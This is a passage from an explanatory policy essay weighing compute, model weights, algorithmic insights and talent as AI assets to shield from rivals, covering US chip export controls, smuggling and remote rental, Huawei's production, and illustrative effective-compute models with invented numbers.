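# Compute, model weights, algorithmic insights or talent: which AI asset most warrants protection from rivals

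## The four assets and what it means to protect one first

Companies and governments that lead in artificial intelligence have four assets that a rival would want: advanced chips and the data centers that house them, the files that contain finished models, research ideas unknown to outsiders, and the people who come up with those ideas. Policy writers call these compute, model weights, algorithmic insights and talent. There is a debate, mostly about the United States and China, over which of them a leader should protect first.

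Nobody can guard all four equally well, because every kind of protection has drawbacks. Export controls reduce chipmakers' sales, and the strictest secrecy rules restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to. The best-known protection so far covers chips. In October 2022, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the US government prohibited the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organizations and restricted the machines and software for making them. People who would protect weights, insights or talent first think this effort leaves a bigger gap elsewhere.

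### From research to deployment

A frontier model is one whose capabilities are at or near the best available at the time. Developers build and use one in roughly five overlapping steps: research, experiments, a training run, post-training and deployment.

In the research step, people propose a change to the model's design, training method or data, and write the code to try it. They then run experiments, training many smaller models to learn which ideas work. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, an analysis of one leading AI company, Tadepalli (2026) points out that researchers cannot test anything without chips, and that chips are idle until someone has an idea to test.

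The ideas that survive go into the training run. Engineers choose the model's size, prepare the text it will learn from, and start a computation that takes more processing than any other part of development. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, Ben Buchanan's 2020 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early text model. The engineers gathered almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes, and ran high-performance computers for days while the model learned to predict the next word. The run produced about 175 billion learned numbers, called weights. At two bytes each, they would fill 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

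Developers now call this stage pretraining, because a second stage, post-training, follows it. In post-training they improve the raw model, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. Post-training changes the weights, so the weights most worth stealing are those saved after it.

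Deploying a model means loading its weights onto chips and letting users send requests. The computation behind each answer is called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* estimated in 2024 that one copy of a frontier model might need only a few dozen chips, that a popular service needs thousands, and that most of the world's AI compute goes to inference.

Every step therefore uses compute. Epoch AI, a research group that collects industry data, counts it under research, training and inference in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives three measures of how fast a company's development is moving, including how the company divides its compute. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and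 infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Defining the assets

Compute is processing power, which in practice means advanced chips and the data centers that house them. Developers use it to train, run and experiment with models. It is a physical good, and chip capacity in use by one user is unavailable to others.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open weights). Others keep them on their own servers (closed weights), and the question of protection applies only to these.

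An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the nonprofit research organization RAND, sorts insights by the stage at which they help. Before and during pretraining, an insight may be a new network design, such as the transformer that underlies today's language models, or a better way to clean data at scale. In post-training, it may be a way to train a model using people's ratings of answers. At inference, it may be a way to make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers from it. The RAND definition excludes weights, raw datasets, compute and general knowledge that is already public.

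Talent means the researchers and engineers who produce insights and know how to put them into practice. It overlaps with insights because part of what a researcher knows exists nowhere else. Researchers take this tacit knowledge, which documents do not fully record, with them when they leave. The transformer illustrates what talent can achieve without more data or compute, since its inventors had about the same amounts of both as earlier researchers.

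The division of AI into inputs is older than the present dispute. Buchanan's CSET report summarized modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan called data, algorithms and computing power the AI triad, and acknowledged that computer scientists had long used the same division. The triad also served to correct an imbalance in policymakers' attention. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, a CSET article in *Foreign Affairs*, Buchanan complained that they gave data and algorithms enormous attention and took computing power for granted.

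The triad leaves out talent and weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds human capital because people produce all three inputs and run the training. Weights are missing because the inputs produce them. A list of all four assets therefore compares a product with the means of making it, which is reasonable as long as the question is what a rival could do with each.

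Data belongs to the triad but is usually left out of discussions about protection. Much of the raw text comes from the public internet, where a rival can collect it too, and the scarce part of data work is often the method, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues already count as an insight. Leaving data out is not fully justified, though. Developers pay people to demonstrate tasks and grade answers, an industry worth an estimated $5 billion in 2023, and a rival that stole a good collection of this material would save time and money.

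*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), from the research firm Rhodium Group, uses a much longer list. It divides the field into eight layers, from raw materials and energy through chips and models to networks, devices and applications, and warns that focusing on chips, cloud services and models gives too flattering a picture of American strength. That criticism mostly concerns who will profit from AI over the next decade. The short list is adequate for the narrower question of who can build a frontier model, and energy fits under compute because a data center can't run without power.

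### Three questions inside one dispute

People who ask which asset "matters most" may mean which one contributes most to capability, which is different from which one most warrants protection. Backpropagation, the procedure by which neural networks learn from their errors, contributes as much as anything, since there would be no frontier models without it. But every student of the subject learns it, so guarding it would achieve nothing.

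They may instead want to know which asset would help a rival most if the leader lost it, which depends on what the rival lacks. Insights help most when a company has plenty of chips but mediocre methods. If it already has excellent researchers but few chips, it gains most from chips. Rhodium Group reports that China's leading model builders have repeatedly named limited access to compute as a core constraint at the frontier, which is some evidence that they are short of compute.

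Someone with a security budget needs to know where extra protection would preserve the most lead time, which is the time a rival needs to match what the leader can do today. Spending more on a very valuable asset can preserve little lead time if the owner already guards it well or if no affordable measure would stop it from leaking. RAND grades defenses on five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker the defenses should withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it judges that attackers are more likely to target the weights.

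These questions are easy to confuse. In a 2026 post on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI, which is a claim about contribution, and then turns to export controls, which are a form of protection. In the same passage, it attributes the closeness of Chinese labs to their talent, loopholes in the controls, and distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. If that is right, chips could contribute the most to capability while additional protection would be more useful if it went to closing the loopholes or guarding model outputs.

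Some critics reject the premise that a leader should choose which assets to lock up. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) argues that export controls can delay a competitor but can no longer determine who leads, because open-weight releases and developer communities spread innovation around the world. On this view, it matters more whether the best engineers still want to build companies in the United States. But delaying a competitor gives the leader more lead time, and the article grants that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose costs. Its argument about engineers is stronger, because a country whose rules drive them away may lose more that way than it would have lost through theft.

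### Five criteria for comparing them

**Value to the rival** is what the asset would let the rival do that it cannot do already. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast weights with insights on this point. Weights give immediate capability, because the thief can run and adapt the model without doing any research. An insight gives what they call a generative advantage, because a better training method can improve every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings. Someone who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to deploy, but could have made each subsequent model more useful.

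**Excludability** is how far an owner can keep others from using the asset. Chips are excludable because whoever holds them can disconnect any user, including a hacker once the intrusion is noticed. Ideas are much harder to restrict. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Weights fall between the two, since a developer can keep them on a few secured servers but cannot recall a copy once someone else has it. Control over people has legal and moral limits. A government can refuse a visa, but privacy and freedom of association rule out most ways of holding on to a researcher.

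An asset's **shelf life** is how long it stays valuable before someone rediscovers it or something better replaces it. Some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. Weights lose much of their value when the next generation of models arrives. A fixed stock of chips also falls behind quickly. The computation that a dollar buys on graphics processors, the usual AI chips, has doubled every two to two and a half years, while the compute behind notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to early 2023.

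**Dependence on the other assets** matters because a thief can use few of these assets alone. Using a stolen training recipe takes chips, data and engineers, although a thief who lacks them can sell the recipe to someone who has them. Using stolen weights takes chips but relatively few researchers. Weights can also reveal some of the insights used to produce them, so losing one asset may mean partly losing another.

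The **burden on the protector** rises steeply with the level of security. RAND's levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice. Levels 4 and 5 require isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-style vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the burden to be heavier for insights than for weights, because insights are contained in conversations and documents, and protecting them interferes with daily work.

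Secrecy has drawbacks for outsiders too. METR, which evaluates AI models and developers, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could accelerate other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still contains the main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot fully check them.

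### A worked example with invented numbers

The criteria are easier to compare with a simple model. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used on it:

E = C × A

C is the quantity of physical compute. A is the efficiency of the methods relative to some baseline, so a method that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute raises A from 1 to 3. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites a comparison in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 design on an English–French translation test with 61 times less compute. Major AI labs use effective compute in their strategic planning, according to *GATE* (2025), which models the economics of AI automation.

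Suppose a leader has C = 10 and A = 3, and a rival has C = 1 and A = 1. The leader's effective compute is then 30 and the rival's is 1. All numbers in this example are invented.

| What the rival obtains | C | A | Effective compute for training its next model | Effective compute behind the best model it can run at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The leader's insights | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
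| Equal chips | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Insights and equal chips | 10 | 3 | 30 | 1 |
| The leader's current weights file | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 |

Chips are worth more than insights here only because the invented gap is tenfold in chips and threefold in methods. If the two gaps were swapped, insights would be worth more. More generally, because the gains multiply, losing one asset raises the value of guarding those that remain. Insights alone add 2 units to the rival's effective compute and chips alone add 9, but together they add 29. A rival that has already stolen the insights therefore gains 27 units from closing the gap in chips, three times what it would have gained before the theft.

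With the weights file, the rival gets a model that took 30 units to train, but not the ability to train one as good. With a tenth of the leader's chips, the rival can answer about a tenth as many requests, if both use the same share of their chips to serve users. The file doesn't improve by itself, so once the leader releases its next generation, the rival has the previous generation's model and is hardly better able to build a successor.

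Talent matters once A can grow. Suppose the leader's researchers triple its A every year, the rival's researchers multiply its A by 1.5, and neither side's stock of chips changes. The rival can now also hire a team as good as the leader's, which gives it the leader's growth rate. The yearly columns below give the effective compute behind the best model available to the rival, ignoring training time.

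| What the rival obtains | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Years until it can train the equal of the leader's current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8.4 |
| The insights, once | 3 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 10 | 15 | 5.7 |
| Equal chips | 10 | 15 | 23 | 34 | 51 | 2.7 |
| Equal talent | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 3.1 |
| One weights file | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 8.4 |
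| (The leader itself) | 30 | 90 | 270 | 810 | 2,430 | |

The weights file is worth the most to a rival for the first two years. Chips overtake it in year 3, and by year 4 talent ranks first. Insights stolen once never rank first, and talent passes them in year 2. Two leaders could therefore agree on every number in the table and still protect different assets, if one is worried about the next twelve months and the other about the next five years.

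The last column also separates the value of an asset from the value of protecting it. Losing the insights would shorten the leader's lead by 2.7 years, and losing the chip advantage would shorten it by 5.7. Suppose a given sum spent on secrecy would lower the chance of losing the insights by 20 percentage points, while the same sum spent on export enforcement would lower the chance of losing the chip advantage by 5. Secrecy would then preserve about 0.54 years of expected lead, and enforcement about 0.28. In that case the money should go to protecting the insights, even though the chip advantage is worth about twice as much to the rival.

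For real methods, A varies with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older network design, at a range of small sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at an easy performance target and 29 times at a harder one, and the paper extrapolates to about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. So a rival with a tenth of the chips might get less than a threefold gain from the same stolen insights. Gains from separate improvements also overlapped. Together, the tested changes made training about 8 times as efficient, while multiplying their individual gains would have predicted almost 22 times. The largest models tested had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for bigger scales are projections.

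*GATE* notes that better methods may lower the cost of existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier. A single A doesn't separate these effects, so the table may overstate how many years a rival needs if it only wants to match today's leader.

The talent row is the most fragile, because it assumes researchers with 1 unit of chips are as productive as researchers with 10. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, where the labor may be human or AI. If the rival had the leader's whole team but a tenth of its research compute, it would progress at 0.1^0.45, or about 35 percent, of the leader's speed. If speed means growth in the logarithm of A, the rival's A would rise about 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, which is no faster than before it hired anyone. By this calculation, the rival's growth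 was slow because it lacked chips, and talent never overtakes chips. But the exponents are modeling assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. With 0.9 on labor and 0.1 on compute, A would grow about 2.4-fold a year, and talent would still overtake chips within five years.

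## The case for guarding compute

In the worked example, chips were worth more to a rival than stolen insights because the invented gap in chips was the wider one. People who would guard compute first think that the real gap between the United States and China is also wide, and that governments can keep it wide. Their argument has five premises:

1. Training, running and improving frontier models takes very large amounts of compute.
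2. Chips are physical goods, so a government can count them and withhold them from particular buyers.
3. The supply of advanced chips runs through a few firms in the United States and friendly countries.
4. A rival that loses access to those firms cannot build substitutes in time.
5. Governments can enforce the restrictions.

If all five premises are true, restricting chips slows a rival's research, training and deployment at the same time. The premise about enforcement has the most evidence against it.

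### What a rival would do with more chips

Compute's most familiar use is training. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that training GPT-4 in 2023 took about 25,000 graphics processors, and cites expert estimates that the number could reach millions by 2030. Developers keep buying more because of scaling laws, which relate the resources that go into a model to how well it predicts text. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes the relationship as a power law, so each equal percentage cut in a model's error requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. The first groups to reproduce GPT-3 either had plenty of compute or had large grants from organizations that did.

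The same paper admits that its focus on deep learning, which needs far more compute than some other AI techniques, biases it toward finding compute important. Researchers also disagree about how much recent progress came from compute and how much from better methods.

Compute also affects the speed of research. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because researchers cannot run everything in parallel. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 on research compute would give a similar speedup of about 1.8 times. Both figures rest on assumptions about how research responds to compute, and nobody has measured the effect directly.

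The third use of compute is running finished models. Parrack puts the US advantage over China at about nine to one, which would let the United States run roughly nine times as many AI workers even if the two countries' models were equally good. If China put half of its one unit of compute into research and an American lab matched that, the United States would have 8.5 units left for deployment against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much.

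RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made a similar point when it predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. That prediction looks premature, since Dan Wang's November 2026 essay for Freedom Frequency, *America and China*, puts American labs six to nine months ahead. But the point about total compute doesn't depend on who has the best model, so deployment is the most robust reason to want a lead in chips.

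### Chips as a chokepoint

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates the inputs and output of AI training on four properties that make an asset easier to control.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
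| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgments of how easily a policymaker could control each asset, not of how much a rival would gain from it.

Large amounts of compute are detectable because they need so much electricity. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which were Nvidia's leading AI chips when the paper came out, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, so it needs an industrial building with a large power supply. An owner might still hide a cluster underground, and a satellite image can't show which models run inside. Compute is also quantifiable because chips have known speeds. Researchers have no comparable measure, since citation counts vary by field and favor older people.

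According to the paper, users rent chips more often than they own them. A government that wants to keep compute from a rival therefore has to control rentals as well as sales.

The chokepoint argument is also based on how few firms can make the chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs more than 90 percent of the graphics processors in data centers. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It prints their circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Developing those machines took decades and billions of dollars, so a competitor can't appear quickly.

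Memory is another bottleneck. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and keep it supplied with data. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, the best chip China's Huawei sold in 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix.

A chip needs all of these stages, so denying a rival any one of them limits how many good chips it can make. But the United States doesn't control every stage, so restrictions on lithography machines and memory work only as long as the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea cooperate.

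### Whether China can build substitutes

Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. In the longer study behind that article, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the gap is wider in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million.

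The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, which Epoch considers implausible, its output would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

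As Chinese memory production grows, processors will become the bottleneck. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch expects it to print circuits about half as dense as TSMC's through 2030. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

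These figures need some qualification. Other Chinese companies, such as Alibaba and Cambricon, also design AI chips. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but much of the work of answering users' requests depends on how fast a chip can read its memory. One of Huawei's newest chips may offer about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300, so the substitutes are better for running models than the gap in H100-equivalents suggests. But Huawei's software makes its chips harder to use fully. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI called the software around Chinese chips unstable and poorly documented, and expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they could get them.

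Some Chinese developers train large models on Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If that is true, Chinese hardware is already good enough for large training runs, and the main problem is having too few chips.

Satellite images allow a more concrete comparison. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI data centers in China. They identified the cooling units on the buildings, calculated how much heat those units could remove, and inferred how much computing equipment the buildings could hold. Then they used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside.

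The estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90 percent confidence interval was 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of that capacity. This supports the argument that outsiders can find a large data center and estimate its size, but their estimate may be off by about a factor of two.

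The gap in capacity between the largest sites is likely to grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Huawei's Horinger data center will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. The record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that pace continued, Horinger would have less than 3 percent of the record holder's capacity in early 2028.

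The gap between the two countries' total compute is much smaller than the 25-to-1 gap between Nvidia's production and Huawei's. Wang puts it at about seven to one, and Parrack at nine to one. This must be partly because Chinese firms also have Nvidia chips, some of which they bought legally. The national gap therefore depends heavily on what China can still import.

### Which Nvidia chips China may buy

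The US government has changed the rules several times since the first controls of 2022. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within the limits. The Trump administration halted exports in April 2025, then told Nvidia three months later that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

By mid-2026 the Commerce Department was also licensing sales of the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 but older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed staff to speed up the approvals. But in July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described negligible deliveries despite a growing group of licensed buyers. Kessler told Congress that month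 that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Part of the obstacle was Beijing, which requires its own import licenses. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American license reportedly covers up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China.

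The rules for newer chips are stricter. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau confirmed that Blackwell chips need a license if the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, even when the buyer is elsewhere. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy these chips without a license for 18 months, although Trump administration officials disputed whether the loophole had ever existed.

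In November 2026 the department introduced a rule to restrict chip rentals. It requires companies to get a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, where Chinese customers could use them remotely. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that the rule also makes it harder for data centers anywhere to give Chinese companies remote access. According to TechSpot, the rule takes effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay.

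As of December 2026, a Chinese company can buy H200s if the American and Chinese governments both agree. It needs an American license for Blackwell chips wherever it operates, and according to TechSpot, Chinese companies cannot legally buy Nvidia's most advanced processors.

### Smuggling and rented chips

At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as quoted in Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

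Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centers in Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang testified Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. The Justice Department is also investigating. But even without smuggling, Megaspeed could weaken the controls by renting out the chips where they were.

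Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, mentioned remote access in his opening statement, alongside smuggling and the use of intermediaries in other countries (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Remote access is the hardest of these to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that researchers have a reasonable idea of how much hardware China makes and acquires, but cloud providers don't publish how much compute Chinese customers rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't enforce its existing policies unless providers have to identify their customers.

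Small leaks matter because China's own production is low. If 1 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output reached Chinese users, they would gain 230,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what Huawei will make that year. Horinger, one of China's largest data centers, has the capacity of about 32,000 Nvidia B300 chips, which would cost about $1.3 billion at Epoch's rough price of $40,000 each. A single intermediary the size of Megaspeed may therefore have supplied Chinese companies with more compute than Horinger holds.

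Smuggling and rentals have given China access to advanced chips despite export controls, but the controls can still keep it well behind in total compute. If 10 percent of Nvidia's output reached China, those chips and Huawei's output would together come to about 3.2 million H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of the Nvidia supply left for everyone else.

### Cheaper training and the two-effect model

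Even a perfect embargo would not stop training from getting cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A rival with few chips might wait until the chips it has are enough to train the model it wants.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, accept this but point out that the leader benefits from the same improvements. They write a model's performance p as

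p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer invests in training compute. The function f_h converts money into computing operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper. The function f_a converts operations into performance and improves as methods get better. As both functions improve over time, it takes less money to reach a fixed level of performance (the access effect), and a fixed sum buys higher performance (the performance effect).

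A hypothetical example of three developers with compute budgets of 100, 10 and 1 units illustrates the two effects. Efficiency rises tenfold each period, all three have access to the improvements, and capability X requires 1,000 units of effective compute.

| Period | Efficiency | Large investor | Mid-sized company | Individual | Who can build X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 1 | Nobody |
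| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | Large investor |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | Mid-sized company too |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Everyone |

Capability X spreads to everyone, but the large investor always has ten times the effective compute of the mid-sized company and reaches each new capability one period earlier. Chip controls are therefore a poor way to deny a rival any particular capability forever, but they are better at preventing the rival from getting it first.

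Pilz and colleagues relax their assumptions one by one. Leaders have increased their spending rather than holding it constant. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Leaders also keep their best methods secret. Both practices widen the gap between leaders and their rivals, but it narrows if a leader publishes its weights or a spy steals them.

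Performance ceilings also reduce the advantage of having more compute. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute adds almost nothing to performance on that task, and latecomers catch up. In direct contests such as financial trading, however, even a slight edge can be worth a great deal.

The model leaves open how long the leader's advantage lasts. If the rival's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it reaches the leader's present level after

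years = ln(gap) / ln(g)

Suppose bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better methods together raise the rival's effective compute tenfold a year (again an invented number). A sevenfold gap then gives about ten months of lead time, and the 3.5-fold gap that Parrack estimates between individual labs gives about six and a half, close to the lead Wang reports. If growth were only threefold a year, the sevenfold gap would give about 21 months. Faster growth therefore shortens the training lead from a given advantage in chips, but it doesn't reduce the advantage in deployment.

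### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that controls encourage China to develop its own chips. According to Epoch, scarcity could push Chinese labs onto Huawei's hardware, and their work would expose faults in Huawei's software. Huawei could then fix those faults and learn what the next generation of models will need. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, adds that Chinese companies have adapted to the shortage by getting more out of each chip, for example by processing many users' requests together.

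Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing would want its own chips anyway. SemiAnalysis itself says that China's government plans for the long term and knows it must secure a domestic supply. Beijing's case-by-case licensing of H200 imports also suggests this, since a government content to rely on Nvidia would have little reason to ration Nvidia's chips. The controls also restrict the memory and machines that Huawei needs to respond. The reply seems stronger than the objection for this decade, because the bottlenecks Epoch identifies are in manufacturing, and better software won't remove them. The objection is harder to dismiss for the 2030s.

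A second objection is that if Nvidia can't sell its chips, Huawei will take Nvidia's customers and use the profits to improve. Before the November rule, Huang had lobbied President Trump to keep export controls loose and let Nvidia sell some chips directly to China, arguing that American companies competing abroad would help push back against Chinese rivals. So far Huawei has too few chips to win those customers outside China. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company put its overseas plans aside because it couldn't satisfy customers at home.

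Nvidia's immediate loss is probably also smaller than the size of the Chinese market suggests. Memory is so scarce that, according to Epoch, even Nvidia is lowering the memory specifications of its flagship chip for next year. While the shortage lasts, other buyers can take many of the chips that Nvidia can't sell to China. The loss would grow if supply caught up with demand.

The third objection is that controls act too slowly. Before restrictions on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, which would mean the restriction took about two years to have its full effect. Anyone who expects the decisive stage of AI development within two years has little reason to prioritize new chip controls.

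Defenders can answer that the older controls are starting to have an effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may slip up to nine months behind their competitors. But Ahmed links this to export controls, a crackdown on distillation and the state of China's own chip technology, so it is hard to say how much the controls contributed.

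Loosening export controls can take effect much faster than tightening them. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

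## The case for guarding algorithmic insights

Export controls limit how many chips a rival has, but not how well it uses them. People who would prioritize guarding algorithmic insights think leaked methods could cancel much of what chip controls achieve.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He predicted that within a few years, algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster of chips 10 or even 100 times as large. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code. Helen Toner, who leads CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a secret may even be a single sentence in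 an internal message.

The case depends on four claims: a better method multiplies the value of all the compute a developer uses with it, it carries over to later models, it is small enough to steal, and AI companies guard it poorly.

### Where the factor of 10 to 100 comes from

Aschenbrenner's argument started from his estimate that AI methods were improving by about half an order of magnitude a year. At that rate, each year's methods need roughly a third of the compute that the previous year's needed for the same result. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a similar rate for language models from 2012 to 2023. A two-year lead in methods would then be equivalent to having about ten times the compute, and a four-year lead to about a hundred times.

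He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. He also guessed that export controls had made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs. If so, one year of leaked methods would offset the controls.

His other reason was that developers were running out of text to train on, which he called the data wall. Once they ran out, a larger cluster would not produce a better model. A developer that found a way past the wall, probably through reinforcement learning or machine-generated data, would have an advantage that a rival couldn't match with more chips.

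Aschenbrenner wanted insights protected years before weights because researchers work out the methods for a very powerful model long before anyone trains it and produces its weights. A spy who stole GPT-4's weights in 2024 would soon have had an outdated model, but one who stole the methods for its successors could have used them for years. Aschenbrenner also thought that securing weights against a foreign government would take years of preparation, so work on both protections might have to start at once, even though the protection for weights would be needed later.

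### What makes an insight hard to guard

The RAND report on algorithmic insights, published on July 20, 2026, is the most detailed study of the problem. It extends a 2024 RAND report on model weights. It divides insights into three categories (training, post-training and inference), which differ in who could use an insight if it were stolen.

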